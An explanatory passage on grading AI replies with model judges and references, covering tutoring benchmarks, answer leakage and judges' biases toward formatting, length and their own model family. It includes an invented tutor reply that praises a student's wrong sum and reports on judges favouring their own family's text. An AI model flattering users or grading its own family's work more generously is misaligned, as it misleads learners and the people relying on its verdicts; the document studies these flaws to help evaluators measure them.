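An evaluator can find conflicts by having the judge answer every question without the reference, then comparing its answers with the references. In *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-5's answers differed from the original reference on 100 of 1,000 SciQ questions and 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions. GPT-4o's differed on 96 and 327. Some of these differences are harmless, such as "secularism" versus "separationism".

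If GPT-4o lost 48.7 points of accuracy on the 96 conflicting SciQ questions and nothing on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 4.7 points (0.096 × 48.7). That is still enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

For each question on which they differ, the evaluator writes one short reply with the reference's answer and another with the judge's answer, and has the judge grade both against the reference. A judge that follows the reference accepts only the reply with the reference's answer. If it rejects both or accepts both, its belief is affecting the grade. A person then checks which answer is right:

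- If the reference is wrong, the evaluator corrects it and grades the replies again.
- If both answers are right, the evaluator adds the judge's answer to the reference.
- If the judge is wrong and overrides the reference, the evaluator uses another judge for that question, or a rule-based verifier.

This check misses questions where the judge and the reference share a mistake. The tested models' replies can reveal some of these, but they also raise many false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and flagged those where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. An automated checker that consulted sources reviewed 998 of the flagged questions. It found that only the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and that the key was right in 65.4%. In the rest, it was uncertain or found both the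 key and the models' answer wrong.

The fault may also lie in the grading program. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 looked for faulty questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model was given the questions with their official answers and replies from some models. People who inspected the questions found problems with about 30, and 98% of the questions that o1 flagged were faulty. Only about one of the 30 had a wrong official answer. In nearly all the others, the grading program had mishandled the replies, so an evaluator should check how the grader matched the answers before rewriting any references.

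## Correct replies that teach badly

Three tutoring models reply to a student who wrote 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. The student added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. The correct sum is 7/8.

| | Candidate reply |
|---|---|
| A | Not quite. 3/4 is 6/8, and 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8. |
| B | What size must the pieces be before you can add them? |
| C | Good work! 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. |

Reply A is correct and shows the working, but it leaves the student nothing to do but copy it. Reply B points the student towards turning quarters into eighths without giving the answer, and a student who works that out can use the idea on the next sum too. Reply C praises the student and confirms the mistake. Many teachers would choose B, yet A agrees best with the correct solution. *Pedagogical quality*, meaning how well a reply helps a student learn, differs from correctness, so an evaluator has to grade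 it separately.

### Two references, two rankings

Suppose the evaluator has two reference responses. One is a worked solution: "3/4 = 6/8, so 3/4 + 1/8 = 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8." The other is a teacher's hint: "Good start. Look at 3/4 + 1/8 again. Are quarters and eighths equally big?"

The table gives each reply's word-overlap F1 with each of the two references, counting every fraction and symbol as a word. It also shows how a careful judge should answer one question about each reference.

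| Reply | Overlap with solution | Same final answer as solution? | Overlap with hint | Same teaching step as hint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | yes | 0.32 | no |
| B | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| C | 0.40 | no | 0.38 | no |

When the solution is the reference, both methods rank A first. Word overlap ranks C second because it repeats the sum, and B last because it has no numbers. The judge gives B and C the same mark because neither contains 7/8, even though B asks a good question and C congratulates the student on a mistake.

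With the hint as the reference, the judge ranks B first because it and the hint both direct the student to the size of the pieces. Word overlap ranks C first because of the word "good" and the repeated sum, and B still scores zero. If the teacher had given the same advice by asking "Is a quarter the same size as an eighth?", word overlap would give B 0.20, A 0.10 and C 0.

A judge that is bad at fractions can't use the hint to tell that A is right and C is wrong, because the hint doesn't include the answer. And if a teacher had suggested drawing a picture, that hint would have been equally good, but B wouldn't match it. The same problem arises with any prompt that has many good replies.

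### The 2023 contest for AI teachers

*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, 2023) describes a contest to generate a teacher's next reply in a dialogue. Building Educational Applications (BEA), a workshop on educational language technology, ran the contest, and eight teams entered. The organisers scored the entries with BERTScore, the embedding-based similarity metric, and DialogRPT, a model trained on human feedback to rank replies. People then rated the top three entries for pedagogical ability. A system called NAISTeacher won both the automatic and the human evaluation.

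This supports the metrics less than it seems to. Human raters saw only the three entries with the highest automatic scores, so one of the others may have taught better. NAISTeacher also chose among GPT-3.5's replies using DialogRPT, which was one of the metrics used to score the entries. Tack concluded that education needs metrics better suited to it.

Replies that would not help the student with the fractions could also raise the scores on these metrics. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, cite one of the competing teams and a later report to warn that replies as simple as "Hello" or "teacher:" can inflate the scores.

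### Eight questions about a tutor's reply

Maurya and colleagues had people answer eight questions about each reply instead of measuring its similarity to a reference. They did this for 1,596 replies to students who had made a mistake in mathematics or were confused. Their benchmark, MRBench, has 192 conversations from two existing collections. Seven language models and an expert teacher replied to all of them, and novice teachers replied to 60. The table shows how often people gave the desired answer for five of these tutors, as percentages.

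| Question | Desired answer | Expert | Novice | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply recognise the mistake? | yes | 76 | 43 | 94 | 85 | 94 |
| Does it show where the mistake is? | yes | 63 | 17 | 84 | 70 | 84 |
| Does it reveal the final answer? | no | 91 | 80 | 53 | 95 | 81 |
| Does it give correct, relevant guidance? | yes | 67 | 12 | 76 | 59 | 77 |
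| Is the student's next step clear? | yes | 76 | 2 | 46 | 61 | 74 |
| Does it fit what the student said? | yes | 79 | 50 | 90 | 89 | 92 |
| What is its tone? | encouraging | 92 | 90 | 38 | 55 | 16 |
| Does it sound natural? | yes | 88 | 35 | 90 | 96 | 91 |

GPT-4's replies were often like reply A. It was very good at finding mistakes but gave away the answer 47% of the time and made the next step clear in fewer than half of its replies. Withholding the answer isn't enough either. The novices did so in 80% of their replies, but they often wrote only something like "this is a good try" and made the student's next step clear in 2%.

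The experts recognised the mistake less often than GPT-4 did. Some of this may be deliberate, because a teacher can ask a question like reply B without first saying that the answer is wrong. But if an evaluator uses teachers' replies as references, those references will have the same gaps. The four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have taught. They judged the replies from the viewpoint of a possible user.

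Maurya and colleagues also asked two language models to answer the questions: Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus 2, which was trained as a judge. Most of the models' scores correlated *negatively* with the human scores. The researchers used one prompt and two fairly small judges, so this is weak evidence about stronger judges.

### Predicting the labels automatically

BEA returned to the problem in 2025 with a contest for graders instead of tutors. More than 50 teams tried to predict human labels for tutors' replies (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*). Four tracks covered whether a reply recognised the student's mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear. The teams had 2,476 labelled replies for developing their graders, and the organisers tested the graders on another 1,547.

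Each label was "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The main measure, macro F1, is the average of the three labels' F1 scores. This matters because most labels were "yes". A grader that always answered "yes" for recognising the mistake would be right 73.6% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 28.3% because it would score zero on the other two labels.

The best entries reached a macro F1 of 71.8% on recognising the mistake, 59.8% on locating it and 58.3% on guidance. Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best scores for recognising and locating the mistake rose to 91.9% and 84.0%. A grader can therefore usually detect whether a tutor noticed the mistake, but not how clearly the tutor pointed it out. People disagree about this too. The six organisers' agreement was substantial but far from perfect, with a Fleiss'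 kappa of 0.64.

In a fifth track, teams had to guess which of nine tutors wrote each reply. The best entry scored 97.0%, so the tutors' styles are evidently easy to tell apart. A grader trained on their replies could learn that a reply in GPT-4's style usually gets a "yes" for recognising the mistake, without learning how to tell whether a reply does so. To rule this out, the evaluator should test the grader on a tutor whose replies were not in its training data.

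### Training a grader on better and worse teaching

Another approach is to train the grader to prefer the better of two replies to the same student. In *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), the better reply asks a guiding question or meets more of MRBench's criteria, and the worse one gives away part of the solution or meets fewer criteria. Replies B and A would make such a pair.

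The trained grader is a *reward model*, which returns a score r(x, y) for a reply y in a conversation x. If y₊ is the better reply and y₋ the worse one, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − m),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is an optional margin by which the better reply should win. With m = 0, the loss is 0.13 if B scores two points more than A, and 2.13 if it scores two points less. After training, the grader needs no reference response.

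The researchers tested their grader, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, on 482 pairs, each with a novice teacher's reply and an expert's improved version. It picked the expert's version 84% of the time. The general judges they tried, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini, stayed below 70% even with detailed teaching guidelines. Reward models trained on ordinary chat did little better than chance, which suggests that people want different things from a chatbot and from a teacher.

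MathTutorBench then measures how often the grader prefers a model's reply to a teacher's. A model's skill at mathematics was a poor predictor of this rate.

| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to a teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 64% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro (a tutoring model) | 94% | 64% |

The 64% for Llama-3.2-3B is suspect because a small model that fails two problems in five is unlikely to teach better than a teacher. The grader may be rewarding replies that only look like guidance. In longer conversations, Llama's figure fell to 45%, while LearnLM's stayed at 66%.

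In *PEARL*, a later study, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. MathTutorBench's grader agreed with the teachers on 50.7% of the pairs, which is about chance, while GPT-5.1 agreed on 78.3%. The grader was trained on single replies, not whole dialogues, so its 84% on expert and novice replies may still hold. But this result is a reason not to rely on it for whole dialogues. GPT-5.1's result also suggests that general models have become much better at judging teaching.

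### Criteria for one prompt

MRBench applies the same eight questions to every reply. *TutorBench*, by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, has separate criteria for each of its 1,490 prompts, which cover six science and mathematics subjects. For each prompt, an expert writes an ideal tutoring reply and derives between 3 and 39 criteria from it. The reference response therefore shapes the grade, but the candidate does not have to resemble its text.

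Important criteria have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as giving away the answer when the student needs a hint, have a weight of −5. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion i, setting rᵢ to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

Σ wᵢrᵢ / (sum of the positive weights).

Here is an invented rubric for the fractions prompt.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
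|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no mathematical error | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Leaves the student a clear next step | 5 | no | yes | no |
| Encourages the student | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Gives away the correct answer | −5 | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | **0** | **0.91** | **0.09** |

Reply B rightly comes first, but C beats A. The penalty for giving away the answer cancels everything A earned for correct mathematics, and C gets a point for its friendly tone. The evaluator can fix this by adding a fifth criterion that subtracts 5 for confirming a mistake, which lowers C's score to −0.36. Scoring a few deliberately bad replies before using a rubric can reveal faults like this one, which are hard to see from the criteria alone.

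Srinivasa and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It agreed with human experts on 78% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 75%. In their 2025 results, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.7%. By late November 2026, Muse Spark led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%, though the list didn't include the strongest models of the autumn. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only prompts on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%.

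An ideal reply can still be a bad standard for a tutor that works in small steps. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI developed with teachers, scored 46.9% on TutorBench, against 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode often gives part of an explanation and ends with a question for the student. Because TutorBench grades a single reply, it gives no credit for what the tutor would say next. This explains only some of the gap, because Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria.

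*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how models reply to students who refuse to work, lose attention or become upset. Its criteria come from published case studies of what helped such students, and a reply has to meet only one of them, because a tutor trying to meet them all would tend to write something broad and vague. For example, a case might list offering a choice of tasks and allowing a short break, and a reply succeeds if it does either. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 55.8% of cases.

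### Using the solution to catch a tutor who gives it away

A worked solution is still useful for grading a tutor, as long as the judge doesn't treat it as an example of what the tutor should write. In PEARL, a method for training tutoring models, the judge reads the problem, the reference solution, a profile of the student and the full dialogue. It then scores eight aspects of the teaching, and the solution helps most with two of them.

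For accuracy, the judge checks that the tutor's explanations, calculations and feedback are right and lead to the reference answer. For *answer leakage*, it checks whether the tutor gave away the answer or a decisive step before the student had a fair chance to work it out. Reply C fails on accuracy, A is accurate but leaks the answer, and B does well on both. The judge ranked A first when it used the reference solution to look for a matching answer, but the same solution can help it rank B first when it grades on these two criteria.

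A program that searched each reply for "7/8" would catch A, but it would miss "Now work out 6/8 + 1/8", which does the hard part for the student. Chang and colleagues count such over-specific hints as partial leakage. The program would also wrongly flag "Yes, 7/8" as leakage when the tutor writes it after the student has found the answer. This is why Chang and colleagues have their judge read the whole dialogue.

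The best-known figure on leakage is from 2023, when ChatGPT, acting as a tutor, revealed the solution 66% of the time. Maurya and colleagues cite it from an earlier study, but OpenAI has long since replaced that model. Newer models still varied widely in leakage control in PEARL's tests. The scores below are out of 100, and a higher leakage-control score means less leakage.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Leakage control |
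|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, before PEARL training | 85.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, after PEARL training | 88.6 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.1's score of 51.6 is a rating from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 revealed the answer in 48.4% of dialogues. The scores depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers used a judge they had trained, GPT-5.1 scored 84.9. Both judges rated Gemini 3 Flash above GPT-5.1, so the order of those two is more trustworthy than the numbers.

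A tutor with suitable instructions can reveal the answer very rarely. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of a programming tutor at the University of California, Berkeley. Both ran on GPT-4, which gave away 47% of the answers in MRBench, but they revealed the answer in only about 6% and 0.4% of their messages. The comparison is rough because the subject was different and a language model did the labelling, but it suggests that the leakage rate depends as much on the tutor's instructions as on the model.

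Low leakage doesn't guarantee good teaching, either. In a blind comparison of dialogues, teachers preferred GPT-5.1 in 52.5% of pairs and the PEARL-trained model in 38.3%, although GPT-5.1 leaked more. Gemini also rated GPT-5.1 higher on accuracy, guidance and adapting to the student.

### When the user wants the answer

Suppose a parent writes, "My daughter got 4/12 for 3/4 + 1/8. What should it be?" Reply A is now the best of the three, and Reply B fails to follow the instruction. A parent checking homework doesn't need a question about the size of the pieces. Withholding the answer can also be wrong with a student who has tried several times and is still stuck. PEARL's definition of leakage permits a direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck or explicitly asks for one.

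MRBench and MathTutorBench mark a tutor down for revealing the answer whatever the situation, which Zhang, Ross and colleagues criticise in *When Help is Unhelpful*. For their own test, TutorMoments, experienced teachers marked moments in transcripts of real mathematics tutoring when the tutor should have either made the work easier or demanded more of the student. The tested model takes over from the human tutor at such a moment and writes three replies, with another model playing the student. A judge decides whether the tested model gave the kind of help the moment needed without doing too much of the student's thinking.

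Models told only to tutor well often helped too much and rarely asked the student to do anything harder. They did considerably better when the instructions explained the trade-off. This suggests that some models can hold back but don't do so by default, though the instructions described much of what the test would reward.

The right amount of help is partly a matter of opinion. When several teachers commented on the same moment, they all agreed 68% of the time about whether it called for support, and 63% of the time about whether it called for demanding more of the student. Measured against the teachers' descriptions, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had an F1 of 0.93 at recognising when a tutor had made work easier, but only 0.64 at recognising when a tutor had demanded more.

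An evaluator should therefore decide what each user wants before grading, and write it into the judge's prompt. If the developer has told the model to act as a tutor, or the student asks for a hint, the judge should penalise leakage. If the user asks for the answer and nobody has told the model to withhold it, the judge should penalise withholding it. If a message fits neither case, such as "3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12?", the user might be content with A or B, so the judge should accept either and reject only C.

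### What students did with the feedback

All of these graders judge the tutor's words. Niousha and colleagues also looked at what students did next, using 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course. Whenever a student's program failed a test, the AI tutor wrote feedback and the student could try again. The only change from the 2024 tutor to the autumn 2025 one was that the newer tutor first looked for likely misconceptions from a list written by the instructors, then addressed them in its feedback.

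GPT-4.1 graded each message on MRBench's eight questions. It then compared the student's code before and after the message to judge whether each sentence of the message had influenced the changes and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. If three of four sentences influenced the new code and the student applied two of those three correctly, the message's relevance is 75% and its success is 67%.

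Better-rated feedback was more relevant on every question the researchers could compare, so the ratings do capture something that matters to students. But on most questions, students applied well-rated and badly rated feedback correctly at similar rates. The exception was the rule against revealing the answer, where students succeeded more often with feedback that broke it.

| Average success | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
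|---|---|---|
| Answer withheld | 50.9% | 53.0% |
| Answer revealed | 67.8% | 79.4% |

The researchers attribute this to students copying the answer. The 79.4% comes from only about 25 messages, because the 2025 tutor rarely revealed the answer. The fractions example shows why success can mislead. After reply A, the student writes 7/8, which counts as a success. After reply B, the student might write 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/16, which is still wrong but shows that the student now knows to make the pieces the same size.

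The two tutors scored similarly on most of the pedagogical ratings, both at least 88%. They differed more in how students responded. The 2025 tutor's feedback was 9 to 21 percentage points more relevant on each of the five assignments. It was much more successful on the first two, but slightly less so on the fourth. The students were different each year, so the tutor may not be the only cause.

Students could also rate the feedback, and did so for about 38% of submissions. Niousha and colleagues conclude that these ratings are more strongly associated with relevance and success than with pedagogical quality, but their figures only weakly support this. They fitted two statistical models to predict whether a student found the feedback helpful, one using the pedagogical labels and the other using relevance and success. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over a model without these measures,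 the two scored 0.0048 and 0.0047, so neither predicts students' opinions to any useful degree.

The study did not measure learning, and a student's opinion isn't evidence of it. Zhang, Ross and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to AI improved students' work during practice but lowered their performance when they later worked without it. To find out whether reply B teaches more than reply A, an evaluator would have to randomly assign each student one of the replies, then give them all a new sum such as 2/3 + 1/6 some days later, with no tutor to ask.

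## How style and length affect the grade

Two replies with the same content can get different grades because one is longer, has headings and bullet points, or sounds more polished. The judge may be biased towards that style in general, towards replies that read like the reference, or towards text from its own model family, as when a GPT judge grades a GPT model.

These effects are easy to confuse because they often shift the grade in the same direction. If GPT-4o writes the references, judges the replies and is also one of the tested models, its replies have the style the judge scores higher, resemble the references and come from the judge's own model family. An evaluator has to change one factor at a time to separate the effects.

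| Effect | How to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Taste in style | Give the judge the same content in two styles, with no reference |
| Resemblance to the reference | Keep the replies and rewrite the reference in another style |
| Favour for the judge's own family | Compare the judge's verdicts with those of people or unrelated judges |

### Judges' taste in style

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of that name by Thakur and colleagues), tested judges' preferences in style. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown (the headings, bullet points and bold type common in chatbot replies). Five judges compared the versions in both orders, without a reference. Because Gemini wrote both versions, a judge's bias toward a model family can't explain a preference between them.

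The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the formatted version minus the share favoring the plain one. A judge with no bias scores 0, and one that always picks the formatted version scores 1. Soumik measured length bias the same way, on 50 pairs in which one version added words but no facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Long over short |
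|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred formatting, but they disagreed about length. All five could tell padding from substance to some extent. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

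Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so the preference might be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. They are a very small sample, and one of them ran the study, but the gap between them and the judges is wide.

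The preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose formatting in mathematics. In creative writing it had no preference, while GPT-4o tended to prefer prose (−0.45). The risk is therefore greatest when an evaluator compares models with different formatting habits on technical questions. These judges date from 2024 and 2025 and differed greatly from one another, so a newer judge may not share their preferences.

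In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the wording instead of the layout. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two judges, instructed not to penalise grammar, style or informal language, graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points essays lost on average.

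| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics, no change lowered the grade by more than 0.40 points on average, and in programming most changes barely lowered it. A judge that can check whether x = 4 has less need to rely on how the answer sounds. A reference might help with essays for the same reason, but Jadhav and colleagues didn't test one.

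### What a reference does to length bias

Length bias has been known since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues lengthened replies that contained a list by adding rephrased copies of the items. The judge models sometimes preferred the longer version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than GPT-3.5 and an early Claude.

Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's length bias, with and without a human-written reference, as the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer reply minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The sample was balanced for length, so they expected an unbiased judge to score close to zero. Llama-3.1-70B had the least length bias of the four judges, and the reference reduced it further, to 1.4%.

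However, zero may be the wrong target, because the human annotators more often preferred the shorter reply. Always choosing the shorter reply matched their choices 53.2% of the time, while always choosing the longer one matched them 43.1% of the time. A judge that copied them perfectly would therefore score around −10%, and by that standard Llama still leaned towards long replies.

The reference may have reduced the bias by giving the judge facts to check, or by giving it a short, natural text to imitate. The prompt encouraged both uses and warned the judge that AI replies are often verbose or repetitive. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

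The same judges strongly preferred the models' replies when comparing them directly with the human-written ones, even though three of the four had given better verdicts when shown the human-written replies as background. Lyu and colleagues suggest that judges favor the style of model-written text. This is plausible but unproven, because the annotators never saw the human replies and might also have preferred the models'.

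A preference for model-written text would explain both results. It counts against the human reply in a direct comparison. When the human reply serves only as the reference, both candidates come from models, so the judge's preference gives neither much of an advantage and the reference can draw the judge's attention to content.

Results on LLMBar give some evidence that references do this. Shi and colleagues found that RefEval raised accuracy by 7.1 points on the adversarial half, where appearances are misleading, and by 3.4 points on the ordinary half.

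### When the judge rewards resemblance

A reference can also create a style bias, if the judge treats its wording and layout as part of the standard. RefMatch, the other prompt by Shi and colleagues, invites this by casting the judge as a "semantic and stylistic matcher". Suppose a user asks, "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?", and two models give the same advice:

- Short reply: "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."
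- Long reply: "Great question! For a hard yolk, follow these steps: **Boil** the egg for ten minutes. **Cool** the egg in cold water. Enjoy your egg!"

The evaluator could have written either of these references:

- Terse reference: "Boil for ten minutes, then cool in cold water."
- Elaborate reference: "Happy to help! For a hard yolk, follow these steps: **Boil** the egg for ten minutes. **Cool** the egg in cold water. Enjoy your breakfast!"

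The table gives each reply's word-overlap F1 with each reference. The last row is the short reply with "ten" changed to "five", a change that would leave the yolk runny.

| Reply | Terse reference | Elaborate reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Long | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Short, but wrong | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Changing the style of the reference reverses the ranking of the two correct replies. With the terse reference, the wrong reply also scores higher than the long correct one.

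A judge should notice the wrong time, but it could still reverse the order of the two correct replies depending on the reference. Both replies give the same advice, so under RefMatch they differ only in how well their style matches the reference. The short reply should win under the terse reference and the long one under the elaborate reference.

Under RefEval's rule against extra content, the greeting and sign-off count against the long reply when the reference is terse, but not when it is elaborate, because the elaborate reference has them too. RefEval also favours brief replies, so with the elaborate reference its rules conflict, and the verdict depends on which rule the judge weights more. If the evaluator wants brevity, it is better to ask for it outright than to let it depend on who wrote the reference.

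RevisEval (Zhang et al.) reports a related pattern in real data. It groups MT-Bench replies by how closely they resemble a reference written by GPT-4. Grades given with the reference matched human judgments more often when the replies were closer to it, while grades given without it were about equally accurate for all groups. This shows that grading against a fixed reference is less accurate for replies that differ from it. It doesn't show that style alone caused the errors, because the similarity measure mixes content with style.

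An evaluator can measure both a judge's general preference for long replies and the effect of resemblance to the reference by grading the same pairs twice, once with elaborate references and once with terse ones. Suppose the judge picks the long reply in 80% of pairs with elaborate references and in 40% with terse ones. The average is 60%, so the general preference for long replies adds about 10 points to an even split. The reference's style moves the result 20 points above or below that average.

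### Favour for the judge's own family

A judge that often picks its own replies isn't necessarily biased, because those replies may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's choices with the majority verdict of three unrelated models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own replies over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The three outside models chose Qwen's replies 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own replies even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

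They measure self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own replies minus the win rate that the outside models give those replies. They assume that a judge picks its own reply with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the judge's bias toward itself, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. A bias of b = 0.2 raises the win rate from 50% to 55% when the replies are equally good, but only from 88% to 90% when the judge's own reply is much better (δ = 2). Self-preference therefore matters most when the judge is ranking models of similar quality.

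It was also much stronger in small judges: 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 2.1 points for the 14-billion one. Some of it was really taste in style. When another model rewrote both sides' replies in the same "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version. (Both were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.)

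Chen and colleagues used no references. Krumdick and colleagues found in their experiments that human-written references narrowed the gap between how judges treated their own replies and other models' replies, but that references the judges wrote themselves made the gap wider than it was with no reference.

That last result could occur without favouritism. A judge that gets a question wrong when writing the reference will probably make the same mistake when it is the model being tested, then pass its own reply because the two match. It would also pass a reply from another model family that made the same mistake.

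Badshah and Sajjad saw no significant self-preference when judges had a reference answer. They used only three older models and 100 questions from each of three datasets, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Both studies concern questions with definite answers, where a correct reference leaves little room for favouritism. A judge grading poems or travel advice could still easily favour models from its own family.

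*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a study of current judges, uses a design that needs no outside verdict. Three judges score texts by models from the same three families as the judges. The scores they give to other families' texts show how generous each judge is and how good each family's texts are. Together, these predict the score each judge should give its own family. Here is an invented example for judge A.

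| | Texts by A | Texts by B | Texts by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | – | 5 |
| Judge C | 6 | 5 | – |

Judge A gives C's texts one point more than judge B does, so A is one point more generous. Judge B gives A's texts 7, so without self-preference A would give them 8. Comparing A with judge C gives the same figure. A actually gives them 8.5, so its self-preference is half a point. Comparing A's score for its own texts with its average for the other models' texts would have suggested two points.

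The study also tests whether a label alone changes the score by attaching different labels, including the names of model families and people, to the same text. Evaluators can avoid any such effect by removing model names and filenames before grading.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to write references in a neutral style. For the egg question, the evaluator would write down the time and the cold water, leave out the greeting and bullet points, and tell the judge that length and layout don't matter. There is little direct evidence for this remedy, but a neutral reference probably loses little when the judge is grading correctness, since Krumdick and colleagues found that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. It doesn't help with a similarity score, because responses are still scored on how closely they match the reference's terse style.

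The evaluator can also put the replies into a common format before judging, as Soumik recommends. A program can do this by stripping out the Markdown. Having a model rewrite every reply, as Chen and colleagues did, removes more of the style. They found that their rewrites changed the meaning very little, but the model could still correct a mistake that the judge was supposed to find.

References in several styles make the grade fairer to different kinds of reply. If each egg reply is scored against the reference it matches best, the short one scores 0.90 and the long one 0.86. But the wrong reply still scores 0.80, so adding references does little for accuracy.

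Extracting the facts before grading deals with accuracy more directly. *Writing Like the Best* (2025) splits a text into sentence-level facts and classifies each as supported by the source material, contradicted by it or neither. "Great question!" would be classified as neither and have no effect on the grade. Three experts checked the method on 150 tasks and found that 83.7% of its classifications were right. The method therefore removes some style bias but adds errors from misclassified facts.

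For short answers, the judge can extract the final answer itself. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues prompted their judge to compare only the final answer with the reference and disregard any explanation. For longer replies, Jadhav and colleagues' experiment with essays shows that telling the judge to ignore style is not enough.

Worked examples may be more effective than a general instruction. Lyu and colleagues' prompt includes a case in which the right choice and the human reference both paraphrase a question, but in different words. Agreement with people was 68.4% with the prompt's two examples and 65.6% without them. The examples also illustrate other things, so only part of the gain may come from greater tolerance for different wording.

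In Soumik's experiment, step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26, so a fix for one bias can introduce another. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests judges on research ideas rewritten in different styles, uses a separate module to identify each text's stylistic features and warn the judge about them. This made judging more robust on the paper's own benchmark, but the improvement may not carry over to conversation.

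Finally, the judge can give separate marks for content and form, but this only works if the evaluator uses them. Soumik had judges score five qualities, including accuracy and clarity, but let them choose the overall winner freely. Agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points. Computing the overall grade from the marks by a fixed rule is safer. A polished style can still raise the content mark, but separate marks make this easier to detect, because the evaluator can reformat a few replies and see whether the content mark changes.

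### When style is part of the instruction

Ignoring style entirely would also be a mistake, because users often care about it. If the user at the stove had asked for a one-sentence answer, the long reply would have failed to follow the instruction, even if its advice was good. If the user had asked for something fun to read aloud to a six-year-old, the cheerful opening would count in the reply's favour.

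Details that look like matters of style can affect whether an answer is correct. The judge prompt by Yan and colleagues lists units among the details to ignore. That is harmless when every answer uses the same unit, but if the correct answer is 5 kilometres, an answer of 5 miles is wrong.

The preferred length also varies with the task. In Lyu and colleagues' data, on questions about a supplied text, always choosing the shorter reply matched people's preferences 65.6% of the time, and always choosing the longer one matched them 28.3% of the time. When the task was to combine several documents, choosing the longer reply matched them 54.8% of the time and choosing the shorter one 42.8%. Canceling the effect of length on every task, as length-controlled win rates are meant to do, can therefore remove something people value.

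Before grading, the evaluator should list what each instruction requires of the response's form. A program can check measurable requirements such as a word limit, and the judge can grade tone separately. Style that the user didn't ask for usually shouldn't affect the grade.

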